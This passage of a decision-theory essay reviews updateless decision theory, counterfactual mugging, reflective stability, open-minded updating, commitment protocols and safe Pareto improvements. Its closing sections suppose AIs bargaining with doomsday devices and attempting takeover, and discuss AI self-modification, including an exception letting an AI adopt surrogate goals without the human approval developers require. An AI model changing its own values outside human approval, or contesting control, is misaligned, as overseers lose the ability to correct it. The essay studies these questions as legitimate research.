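| Bet 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $9 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $21 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $45 if it comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

Every bet is favourable, but a gambler who takes them all is certain to lose $1. For instance, if the first tails comes on toss 3, Bet 3 pays $21, Bet 4 costs $22, and the other bets are void. A gambler who takes only the first n bets has an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, which is almost $2 when n is 10.

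Suppose the gambler decides on the bets one at a time, faster and faster, finishing them all within an hour, and is sure that no decision will influence the later ones. Taking each bet then raises the expected gain, whatever happens with the others. A plan to stop after ten bets doesn't help, because the gambler will still have a good reason to take the eleventh.

Arntzenius and colleagues hold that such a gambler can be perfectly rational. They defend the same verdict about Eve, who takes infinitely many pieces of Satan's apple and loses Eden, by replacing her with a team of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece. Adviser 37 knows that recommending piece 37 will not change what anyone else recommends, so he is right to recommend it. The same is true of every adviser, and together they get Eve expelled though none of them has made a mistake. On this view, Eve loses Eden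 because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational.

This defence assumes what Meacham calls the Binding Principle, that if a decision theory has bad results only for agents who cannot bind themselves, those results do not count against the theory. The principle would excuse many failures, including some that involve no infinite series. In one example, a man is halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour from each, and believes that Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in whichever city he will end up in. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will then eat anyone still in the desert, which is a worse way to die. If he follows CDT, every few steps towards Aleppo make him more confident that Death is there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. He wanders for four hours, growing thirsty, before going to the nearer city. If he could bind himself,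 he would choose a city and walk there.

EDT can also recommend bets that an agent would do better to rule out in advance. Meacham retells an example of Arntzenius's about ten baseball games, in each of which the Yankees have a 90% chance of beating the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win. Whichever it hears, an agent following EDT prefers the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet on them costs less. It therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and should expect to lose $7 over the series. Betting on the Yankees every time would bring an expected gain of $7, and an agent able to bind itself before hearing the predictor would do that.

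Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because a problem in which the agent can bind herself is a different problem, and good advice there does not make up for bad advice in the original. Similarly, nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice to ordinary people because omniscient people would do well by following it. Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a disaster does not count against a theory if no theory could have avoided it without binding. This principle does not excuse CDT or EDT, because another rule avoids these disasters without binding.

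### Cohesive decision theory

Under Meacham's rule, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. A strategy S assigns an act to every decision problem, and its value is

Σ P₀(w if S) × U₀(w)

Here w ranges over the ways the world might turn out, and P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The agent finds a strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her current decision problem. The rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how one reads "P₀(w if S)". Meacham calls the rule cohesive decision theory ("committal" in an earlier draft).

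The rule allows the gambler to stop after ten bets, even though no stopping point is best, and it requires the man in the desert to go straight to one of the cities. Like UDT, it does not require the agent to have made a plan. It also takes account of what she learns, because a strategy can assign different acts depending on what she believes.

People often ask Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities when she now has better ones. Meacham answers that this begs the question. If "reasonable" means whatever standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes that standard decision theory is correct. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, she is already being reasonable. This reply blocks a quick refutation of cohesive decision theory, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to trust beliefs that predate all their evidence. Meacham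 acknowledges that an agent's initial probabilities might be a poor choice, and suggests using the probabilities that someone with no evidence ought to have.

Meacham also admits that the rule has some strange consequences. Suppose a woman with a drinking problem enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but believes she will probably drink if she goes. Under the rule, she should go, because the best strategy is to go and not drink, and the rule evaluates strategies as if she were sure to follow them.

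For an agent whose goals change, the rule's advice depends heavily on which utilities the formula uses. Meacham gives a second version that uses the agent's present utilities and her best estimate of her initial probabilities. Consider the hundred pills that each weaken Gandhi's pacifism. If the rule uses his initial utilities, he stops after ten pills, as the original Gandhi wanted. If it uses his present utilities, at every stage he favours a strategy of taking ten more, and he ends up taking all 100. So the rule protects his original values only if he keeps acting on them after he no longer holds them.

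### Counterfactual mugging

UDT gives much the same advice as the evidential version of Meacham's rule, though it describes the agent as a program choosing what its own code will return. Its standard test is a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that predicts people perfectly, has tossed a fair coin. If it landed tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it landed heads, Omega gives you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. Omega tells you the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

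Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying is simply a loss of $100. An agent following CDT refuses because paying can't cause anything good. An agent following EDT refuses as well, since it already knows how the coin fell and paying would not be evidence of any reward. Either of them, if asked before the toss, would have given up to $4,950 for some way of binding itself to pay. A UDT agent pays without being bound, because paying on tails is part of the policy that was best by its prior.

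Refusing looks worse if the game is symmetrical. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who would pay either way always end up $9,900 richer, and people who never pay get nothing. But paying is easier to accept in this version than in Nesov's, because the person who pays also collects, whereas in Nesov's game someone who sees tails pays and gets nothing back.

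The forum post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* adapts a harsher case from the philosopher William MacAskill. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box contains a glitter bomb, which would take you hours to clean up, and the left-hand box contains a real bomb, which would burn you to death. Omega, now long dead, put the real bomb there only if it predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing a real bomb in the left. It gets such predictions wrong once in a trillion trillion times.

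Let B be the disutility of burning to death and C the disutility of cleaning up. A policy of taking the left-hand box even when you see a bomb has an expected disutility of B/10²⁴, because you would see a bomb only if Omega had made a mistake. A policy of taking the right-hand box has an expected disutility of almost exactly C. The left-hand policy is therefore better unless B is more than 10²⁴ times C, so a UDT agent takes the left-hand box even when it can see that doing so will kill it. MacAskill and several other philosophers regard advice like this as a decisive objection.

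The post replies that the debate confuses two questions. Decision theory is about which act is rational, and its critics may be right that choosing to burn to death is not. "Commitment theory" is about what an agent should make its later self do, rational or not. Nearly everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be worthwhile, so the post suggests making a single commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. On this view, someone who has made that commitment and then meets the bomb made a good bet and was extremely unlucky.

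This resembles James Joyce's defence of CDT, which also separates what to do from what to become. The separation makes UDT's recommendations easier to accept, but an agent that has to commit does so at a particular time and, like son of CDT, cannot influence predictions made before then. The post argues that this hardly matters to people, since nobody predicted their earlier selves accurately enough. It also concedes that whether a person could keep the commitment with a bomb in view is an empirical question.

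### Whether UDT would leave itself alone

The main argument for UDT is that an agent following it should never want to modify itself. A CDT or EDT agent can foresee that it will refuse to pay Omega, and would rather have a successor that pays. A UDT agent ranks policies the same way before and after the toss, so it would gain nothing by binding its later self, which will already do what its present self wants.

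This is an intuition, and for years nobody had formally proved it. In *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (August 2024), Abram Demski imagines an opponent who argues that any departure from updatelessness gives the agent a reason to modify itself. Demski replies that he knows of no theorem showing that UDT itself avoids this, so UDT's stability is only a conjecture.

Seven months later, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched several such theorems in *Understanding Trust*. They say an agent's properties "tile" when its earlier stages don't want to change them in its later stages, which is close to reflective stability.

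The simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends only on how the agent outwardly behaves. Suppose that under one policy, a robot rewires itself with a soldering iron so that it will open a certain door tomorrow. Under another, it only pretends to use the iron and opens the door tomorrow anyway. The robot's outward behavior is the same, so the two policies are equally good. Every policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart without one, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

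This assumption is weaker in one important way than the one behind Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents, which was that the environment does not respond to the agent's policy at all. The fairness assumption allows predictors to respond to what the agent would do, but rules out rewarding or punishing it for how it reaches its decisions, as Upsilon does when it pays agents for choosing alphabetically.

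Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because one enormous calculation settles every choice in advance and no stage of the agent has to trust another. A real agent must think again in new situations. The interesting question is whether it can trust a successor whose choices it cannot yet work out.

UDT 1.0, the earlier version, comes closer to this. It also relies on the prior, but chooses only its response to the present observation while remaining uncertain about its other responses. As a result, its responses may be poorly coordinated. Suppose someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round and asks again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will press red in the other round with probability r, pressing red is worth 5r dollars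 and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r) dollars. Red looks better whenever r is above 2/3, so the agent may get $5 when it could have had $10. It would then have a reason to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to exclude such traps. One way is to assume that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but, as Demski and colleagues admit, this almost assumes that the agent's choices are good. Their most detailed theorem uses five other assumptions:

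- A self-modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not itself a self-modification.
- It is worth the same as an act that looks identical from outside, given that the later self will choose that response anyway.
- The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, though it need not know what the later self will choose.
- It is certain that the response its later self finds best will also fit best with the best thing it can do now.
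- It expects the later self's choice to turn out at least as well as the best response it could name now.

Under these assumptions, fixing the later response now cannot be better than leaving it to the later self. The last assumption is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. They call their results mathematical sketches and expect any realistic theorem to still restrict self-modification somehow. One reason they give is that an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences in a finite time.

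Even a complete proof would show only that a UDT agent would choose to stay as it is. Wei Dai, who first stated the theory, is now unsure whether it is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents that nobody can identify. The agents are paired at random for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. If a tenth of them follow CDT and the payoffs are those of the earlier game between an agent and its copy, the UDT agents do best by cooperating, and average 1.8. The CDT agents defect and average 2.8, so they would not want to switch to UDT.

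Dai also points out that UDT avoids one source of instability by assumption. Its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking any one copy as "me". Many people, however, care about themselves in a way that depends on who they are at the moment. Someone about to be duplicated might prefer $150 for the second copy over $100 for the first, but after the duplication, the first copy may well prefer its own $100. Keeping the same prior does not prevent this reversal. Adopting a utility function like UDT's would, but a person might not want to give up that kind of self-concern.

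### A prior formed in ignorance

A UDT agent uses its prior, the probabilities it started with, to choose what it will do in every possible future. In a textbook problem, the prior is the description of the problem, which is true. But an actual agent has to find out which problem it faces, and its prior may contain many mistakes.

Demski illustrates the difficulty by repeating the counterfactual mugging. After you pay Omega the first $100, it returns every week, forever, to ask for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 for each week in which you would have paid on tails. Under the prior, always paying has an expected value of $4,950 a week, so a UDT agent always pays. After 100 weeks it has given Omega $10,000 for the sake of a world it knew from the start wasn't real. Demski expects that many people who would happily pay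 for the first few weeks would feel foolish by the hundredth.

In another version, Omega uses a digit of a mathematical constant instead of a coin. Before calculating the digit, you might give even odds on whether it is 0 or 1. Afterward, you know that the other value was never possible, but a fully updateless agent still pays every week for the sake of that impossible case.

In Demski's other example, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of being in Lizard World and a 50% chance of being on Earth. The lizards value updating for its own sake, and they reward agents whose policy is to act on what they have learned, wherever they are. The agent finds itself on Earth, and Omega asks for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth R dollars, a policy of paying is worth ½ × 4,950 by the prior, and a policy of refusing is worth ½ × R. When R is above 4,950, the UDT agent refuses to pay because of the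 lizards' reward, even though it knows it is on Earth and will never receive it.

Lowering the probability of Lizard World doesn't remove the problem. At a probability of one in a million, a reward worth about $5 billion would have the same effect. To learn about an unfamiliar world, an agent needs a broad prior, which gives some weight to a great many possibilities, including worlds like this. So the agent may learn which world it is in and still act for the sake of rewards in another. The claim that UDT "solves" counterfactual mugging assumes that nothing else in the prior interferes.

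Demski's imagined opponent objects that a UDT agent gives up something in its actual branch only when it has a good reason to, and that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. An agent can also think that someone else's beliefs, or its own later beliefs, are more accurate than its current ones without knowing them in detail. A UDT agent with a broad, ignorant prior could therefore see the problem and decide to change, so Demski doubts that it would be stable. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* do not rule this out, because an agent with limited reasoning ability may not meet their assumptions.

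Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, asks how far back an updateless agent should go when choosing its policy. Proponents of updateless decision theory (UDT) disagree. The most extreme view is that the agent should honour commitments it would have made before it existed, since someone may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. At that point, it would have known only what it could work out about the universe by reason alone.

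Evidence usually corrects an ordinary agent's poor prior, but an updateless agent keeps judging its policies by the prior it started with. Wyeth is especially worried that if the agent also keeps relying on its early beliefs about logic and mathematics, it could follow a foolish policy forever because of one mathematical mistake. Demski and colleagues have the same concern about agents with limited computing power, whose first beliefs can be almost anything because they have not yet had time to think.

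### What the agent allows itself to learn from

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updatelessness, describes the difficulty as a trade-off between learning and strategy. Suppose Omega might one day base a counterfactual mugging on whether the trillionth digit of π is odd or even. An agent that works out the digit and lets it guide everything it does will refuse to pay if the digit goes against it, and so loses the benefit of being an agent that pays. But the digit might also be useful elsewhere, perhaps in a quiz. If the agent knew where it would need the digit, it could arrange to use it there and ignore it everywhere else. Usually it doesn't know, and it faces the same decision about every other fact.

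Soto argues that an agent that learns everything and decides afterwards what to use faces the same problem in that later decision. If the decision depends on what the agent has learned, other agents can exploit that dependence. Otherwise, the agent is relying on its prior again.

Yudkowsky replied that this makes updateless agents sound afraid of information, when updatelessness protects them from being harmed by it. For an updateless agent, learning means responding to news in the way its past self would have wanted. It never needs to stay ignorant, because at worst it can look at the news and then do what it would have done without it.

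A version of the mugging in *Understanding Trust* supports him. Omega uses a coin with an unknown bias, every bias being equally likely, and lets you watch some practice tosses first. Suppose the payoffs are Nesov's and you see 100 tails in a row, so the chance of tails on the next toss is 101/102. If Omega's forecast concerns what you would do after seeing this particular record, the best policy is to refuse, because the chance of heads is too small to justify paying $100. If Omega instead pays you $10,000 on heads with a probability equal to your chance of paying, averaged over all the records you might have seen, the best policy is to pay even after 100 tails. A UDT agent gets both cases right by its prior, and it uses the evidence from the practice tosses only in the first case, where Omega uses it too.

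Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn in this sense, and says his argument never depended on denying it. The agent still has to decide in advance which of its actions may depend on which information, and it can get that wrong. No rule settles this choice for every prior, so agents with different priors will choose differently and may conflict.

In the game of Chicken, acting on a wrong prior can lead to a large loss. With the payoffs used earlier, throwing out your steering wheel has an expected payoff of 1 − 11p and keeping it has an expected payoff of −p, where p is the probability that the other driver throws theirs out. An updateless driver whose prior puts p at 0.05 expects 0.45 from throwing the wheel out and −0.05 from keeping it, so the driver throws it out at once. If p is actually 0.5, the expected payoffs are −4.5 and −0.5, and keeping the wheel would have been better.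 The driver could have studied other drivers before deciding, but if those drivers foresaw this, they would have a reason to throw out their own wheels and make the driver swerve. Whether studying them is worthwhile depends on how likely they are to do this, which the driver can estimate only from the prior.

Yudkowsky is right about what an updateless agent can do with information, but his reply doesn't answer Soto's objection. A UDT agent cannot do better, by its own prior, than follow its policy. That guarantee is worth a lot if the prior fits the world the agent lives in, but very little if the prior gives most of its weight to very different worlds.

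Wyeth suggests that an agent should use EDT to choose its policies, based on everything it knows at the time. It would handle the predictors it has learned to expect, and would not have to follow what it would have wanted before it knew anything. This would be less tidy than UDT, because EDT can recommend switching to another decision theory, and the agent might go through a series of obscure self-modifications. The agent could also still commit too early, since if it were free to rewrite itself from the start, it would do so while it knew almost nothing. Wyeth therefore advises against letting a new agent modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it.

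## Commitments that can be revised

An updateless agent may be harmed forever by an early mistake, while an agent that updates on everything can lose to any rival that commits first. There are many positions between these two. If an agent is going to learn three facts, it can commit to ignoring any combination of them, which gives it eight options, from ignoring none to ignoring all three. It can also make a commitment that lapses, that binds only after a delay, or that does less damage when it fails.

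### Resetting the prior

A prior gives no guidance about possibilities the agent has never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), ask what an updateless agent should do when its awareness grows. A closed-minded agent keeps to its old plan, which may no longer be possible. For example, a board game player may discover that the rules forbid the move they had planned.

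When an open-minded agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it resets its prior to the probabilities it should have assigned when it became updateless, had it known of that possibility. It then follows the policy that was best by those probabilities, among those consistent with what it has already done. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent still doesn't count its observations as evidence.

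Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a predictor. The predictor foresees how Alice will respond and moves first, and Alice sees its move before making her own. She gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she goes straight, −1 if she swerves after the predictor goes straight, and −10 if they crash. A normal predictor goes straight only if it foresees that she will then swerve. A "crazy" predictor always goes straight. Let p be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy.

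| Alice's policy | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve if the predictor goes straight | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Alice should therefore swerve when p is above 1/10.

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She resolves always to go straight and expects every predictor to swerve. Then she sees one go straight, and it occurs to her that some predictors might go straight whatever she does. If she is closed-minded, she goes straight and crashes. If she is open-minded and decides that p should have been 0.3, she concludes that her old policy was worth −3 and swerves.

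If she decides that p should have been 0.05, her old policy was worth −0.5, which is better than −1. She therefore goes straight, even though she can work out that the predictor must be crazy, because a normal one would have foreseen her choice and swerved. An agent that updated on what it saw would swerve regardless of p.

### Exploiting an open mind

When p is 0.3, a normal predictor can exploit Alice. It foresees that if it goes straight, she will think of crazy predictors, reset her prior and swerve. So it goes straight, and she gets −1. If she had been closed-minded, the predictor would have swerved and she would have got 0. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary's best policy is to make the agent aware of something, and the agent then does worse against that adversary than its old policy would have done.

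They define two kinds of open-minded agent. One always adopts the policy that was best by its reset prior, and so may be exploitable. The other does the same unless revising its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps a policy it previously found acceptable. In Alice's game, the unexploitable agent always goes straight. When p is 0.3, that policy is worth −3 by its reset prior, compared with −1 for swerving.

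No rule can always be both optimal and unexploitable, because normal and crazy predictors look the same to Alice when they go straight. If she swerves, she gives in to the normal ones, and if she doesn't, she crashes into the crazy ones. She can't avoid this by refusing to revise her commitment when someone wants her to, because she can't tell when someone does.

Macé and colleagues prefer the optimal version. Their reasoning is persuasive because the −1 in the table already includes what Alice loses to normal predictors.

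They also assume that every normal predictor foresees how Alice will change her mind. Suppose only a fraction e of them do, and the rest expect her to go straight regardless, so they swerve. Being ready to swerve is then worth

−(p + (1 − p)e)

If e is 0.1, this is better than −10p when p is above about 0.011. An open-minded agent loses much less when few others can predict what it will do after its awareness grows.

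An open-minded agent may still want to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would do so only if at least one of three conditions held:

- Staying open-minded takes more computation.
- The agent expects that staying open-minded could give it beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse.
- Others treat closed-minded agents differently, perhaps because a fixed policy is easier to simulate and so makes a more effective commitment.

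The second condition would apply to Gandhi before he took any of the hundred pills if being open-minded extended to his values. Macé and colleagues leave open whether open-mindedness should extend that far. The third condition brings back the pressure to commit early.

### Where the new prior comes from

Alice's choice depends on whether the reset p is above 1/10, and there is no agreed way to set p. If she gives equal probabilities to the two kinds of predictor, p is 1/2 and she swerves. If she instead thinks about how such predictors might have evolved, she might settle on 0.02 and go straight.

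One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, requires an agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities when it adds a new possibility. It doesn't determine how probable the new possibility should be. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, argues that an agent needn't always keep even the old ratios. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give a probability of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then discover that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4. Jan is then twice as likely to be a liberal as a conservative, whereas before the two were equally likely.

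Pettigrew then takes six arguments for the standard rule of updating on evidence and applies them to awareness growth, where they no longer lead to the same conclusion. Some place no limits on the new probabilities, while others place limits that he finds implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence.

Alice could be in the same position as Jan's friend. If she learned of crazy predictors and ten kinds of normal predictor at the same time, and assigned each kind equal probability, p would be 1/11 and she would go straight. An adversary that controls which possibilities she learns about might therefore control what she does.

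Adding hypotheses along the way has another drawback. If an ordinary Bayesian gives the true hypothesis some probability at the outset, their predictions are guaranteed to eventually match those of the true hypothesis. Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from an earlier proposal for Bayesians who add hypotheses as they learn. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2022) shows that this proposal loses the guarantee. A modified version restores a form of it.

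### Learning that comes late

Some proposals let an agent change its probabilities even when it has thought of nothing new. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, on LessWrong, uses "open-minded updatelessness" for any approach that allows some changes without fully updating on evidence. Abram Demski defines two conditions of this kind in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*. Here P₀ is the agent's prior, and Pₙ is what its beliefs would be if it had updated on its first n weeks of observations.

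Under Eventual Learning, the agent in week t follows the policy that is best according to P_f(t), where f(t) never falls and grows without limit. For example, the agent might always act on the beliefs it would have had 50 weeks ago. When Omega asks for $100 every week because of the same coin toss, this agent pays for about a year and then stops, because by then even its delayed beliefs include the result. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, since its delayed beliefs never include the latest toss. It also stops acting for the sake of Lizard World about a year after learning that it is on Earth.

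The agent gives up consistency over time, since its original prior favoured paying forever. A rival can also exploit the delay by committing to a threat and waiting a year, after which the agent will treat the commitment as a fact and may give in. Eventual Learning doesn't require a delay, since an agent that updates at once also satisfies it. Demski wants the learning to be slow, so that an agent can still come to pay when Omega uses fresh coins, but does not insist that rationality requires Eventual Learning.

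Learning-UDT is a stricter condition. For every n, there must be some time after which all the agent's decisions are best according to Pₙ. This includes P₀, so after some point the agent never acts against its original prior. But when Omega keeps using the same coin, paying every week is best according to P₀, and refusing every week is best according to the beliefs that include the result, so no agent can satisfy both. An agent can satisfy Learning-UDT only if its prior largely excludes worlds in which a single event creates such conflicts forever.

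Demski concedes that reality might contain such worlds, so an agent with this prior could be wrong. He compares the restriction to a common assumption in learning theory, that the environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes this about the actual world, but an agent that takes traps seriously enough may never explore. It is an open problem whether any prior is both broad enough for an agent to learn from and narrow enough to satisfy Learning-UDT.

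### Values that reach into other worlds

In the discussion below Demski's essay, a commenter doubted that UDT has a problem with learning. Demski replied with the example of a program that can make rainbows or puppies, only one of which is valuable. Each is equally likely to be the valuable one, and the program will receive conclusive evidence about which it is. Making rainbows is worth 100 if they are valuable, and making puppies is worth 90 if they are. Always making rainbows is therefore worth 50 on average, and following the evidence is worth 95, so a UDT program follows the evidence.

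But suppose that if rainbows are valuable, the rainbows the program would have made had the evidence favoured puppies also count, and likewise for puppies. Always making rainbows then gives 200 if rainbows are valuable, for an average of 100, while following the evidence still gives 95. So the UDT program ignores the evidence and makes rainbows, even when it knows that only puppies are valuable. Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbors", and a broad prior is likely to contain some.

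One solution is to choose a policy by bargaining between the hypotheses. In Demski's simplest example, you have $500 and Omega tosses one coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100 up to five times. If it lands heads, you get $10,000 for each time you would have paid. Bargaining picks the policy that maximizes the product of the amounts you would end up with in the two cases. That policy is to pay twice, which gives 20,500 × 300 = 6.15 million. A UDT agent that cares only about the average would pay all five times.

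Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a general proposal. The agent divides its prior into hypotheses and works out how well it would do under each if it simply updated on what it learned. It then picks the policy with the highest product of gains over that fallback across the hypotheses. Always making rainbows would be a loss under the puppy hypothesis, so the program goes back to following the evidence. *Geometric UDT* presents the proposal as a way to handle uncertainty about values, but Demski thinks it applies equally to uncertainty about which prior is correct.

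The result depends on how the agent divides its prior. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, the agent refuses Omega's original offer, because accepting can only make things worse under the tails hypothesis. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, the offer counts as a gain and the agent accepts. The product is also of little use when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Any gain under one is then a loss under the other, so no option counts as an improvement on the fallback, even if there could be gains under every other hypothesis.

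### Thinking freely

Another approach is to update on the results of computations but not on observations. An agent that does this pays Omega when the bet depends on a coin toss but refuses when it depends on a digit of π that it has worked out. The distinction has some appeal because the coin could have landed either way, whereas the agent was unsure of the digit only because it hadn't done the calculation.

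The proposal appeals mainly because the agent never has to regret thinking. It has no reason to commit hastily for fear of what it might work out, so a commitment race should end sensibly. However, the agent loses money whenever Omega bases an offer on mathematics, which the proposal's supporters think would rarely happen.

Martín Soto doubts that the line between computation and observation is sharp. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no clean boundary between truths we can know by reason alone and truths we learn from experience. For instance, an agent that reads a digit of π off a calculator both makes an observation and learns the result of a computation. Soto accepts that this may not matter in practice if all powerful agents draw the line in the same place.

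Soto's more serious objection is that other agents may not follow the rule. Suppose Alice can read a rival's code and works out that it will go straight. The rule has her act on the results of computations, so she swerves. A rival that knows this has a reason to write "always go straight" into its code. The rule is safe if everyone follows it, but Soto expects that agents with different priors might commit themselves before they can converge on it.

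Supporters reply that an agent could make up for this with other means of commitment, such as building a second agent to negotiate for it. Soto answers that the first agent would have to design the second before it had thought much about the situation. One supporter accepts some losses of this kind in exchange for being able to think freely. But if Soto is right about how early rivals would commit, the losses would come in bargaining, where the stakes may be highest.

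### A delay before the commitment binds

If agents can't agree on how to reason, they might still agree on how to make commitments. Under the boomerang protocol, everyone would register commitments with a trusted system, such as a blockchain or an international body. A commitment would become binding only after a fixed delay, and its maker could cancel it until then.

Suppose two drivers each get 10 for going straight while the other swerves, −20 for swerving while the other goes straight, and −100 if they crash. The delay is one minute.

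1. One second into the game, Alice registers a commitment to go straight. A second later Bob, who hasn't yet seen hers, does the same. Without a delay, they would now be certain to crash.
2. During the next minute, they both find out that Alice was first. Under the protocol, only Bob, whose commitment becomes binding later, can make his final decision depend on hers.
3. Each submits a final decision in a coded form that nobody can read yet. Alice keeps her commitment, and Bob cancels his if Alice keeps hers.
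4. After the deadlines, they reveal what they submitted. Bob's commitment lapses and he swerves.

The decisions have to be secret, because otherwise Alice could make hers credible early and the drivers would race to do that instead. Anyone who learns a final decision before the deadline may therefore cancel the commitment.

The delay also leaves time for a better deal. Under an additional rule, Bob can let Alice's decision depend on a commitment he makes later. He offers to stop his car, declare that she is the braver driver and pay her 1 if she cancels her commitment and stops too. Alice then gets 11 instead of 10, and Bob loses 1 instead of 20.

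The protocol does not remove the advantage of registering first, and Bob could still refuse to back down. It also works only if agents can't easily make commitments elsewhere. Alice might announce her decision publicly and pay someone else to submit it in code, so that nobody could prove they knew it and cancel her commitment. The protocol's designers think the hardest part is getting people to adopt it, and an agent that already has an advantage in making commitments would have little reason to agree.

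### Keeping the demand and reducing the damage

An agent might promise to withdraw its demand if it turns out to conflict with someone else's. But DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), points out that others could exploit the promise by demanding more, much as the normal predictor exploits Alice. A safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, is a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. It avoids this exploitation by keeping the demands the same and changing what happens when they conflict.

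One example is a surrogate goal, a form of self-modification. Suppose the neighbour again threatens the prospector with a feud to get the spring. A feud would lower the neighbour's utility by 3 and the prospector's by 8. The prospector takes a pill that creates a deep attachment to a scarecrow, and becomes exactly as likely to give in to a threat to burn the scarecrow as to a threat of a feud. Burning it would lower the neighbour's utility by only 2.9, so the neighbour threatens that instead. If the neighbour carries out the threat, the prospector is no worse off by their original standards.

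If the prospector gives in with probability c, and the neighbour otherwise carries out the threat, the pill saves the neighbour 0.1(1 − c) and the prospector 8(1 − c). The improvement is safe in the sense that neither number is negative, whatever c is. The successor will be upset if the scarecrow burns, but the prospector who chooses the pill prefers that to a feud.

Agents can also agree to fall back on a less destructive kind of conflict. DiGiovanni describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. Each could keep its demand but add a clause that applies if they fail to agree and the other has a similar clause. Both would then try to take over without doomsday devices. They might even simulate a war and honour the result. They don't have to agree on what is fair, which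 the two AIs with different bargaining solutions could not do.

However, agents may not want to take part. If conflict becomes less harmful, each side may demand more, as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. The neighbour would be worse off if the scarecrow made the prospector more stubborn. Each party may therefore insist that its own participation not change the other's demands. A stricter requirement is that the other demand what it would have demanded had it known beforehand that its counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded 50% had it known the counterpart wouldn't, meets only the weaker requirement. DiGiovanni leaves open which requirement is needed.

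The parties may also prefer different safe improvements and fail to agree on one. DiGiovanni reports conditions under which agents would choose the same one, but the proofs assume that the agents commit independently and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments.

An earlier commitment can also rule out an improvement by accident. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone. Surrogate goals also arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other commitments about bargaining.

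### Deferring the choice

An agent can also postpone irreversible choices until it better understands certain questions, such as how to set a prior, what counts as a decision, and how to allow for possibilities it hasn't thought of. Naming these questions in advance gives the agent a point at which to stop waiting, which the immortal who never drinks the wine lacks.

Waiting could have helped Alice in the game where one person proposes how to divide some money and she accepts or refuses. Alice is afraid of a conflict, so she commits to accepting any offer above 20%. Later she learns of a policy she would have preferred, which is to accept unfair offers just rarely enough that the proposer doesn't gain by making them. But everyone already knows from her commitment that she will accept 21%.

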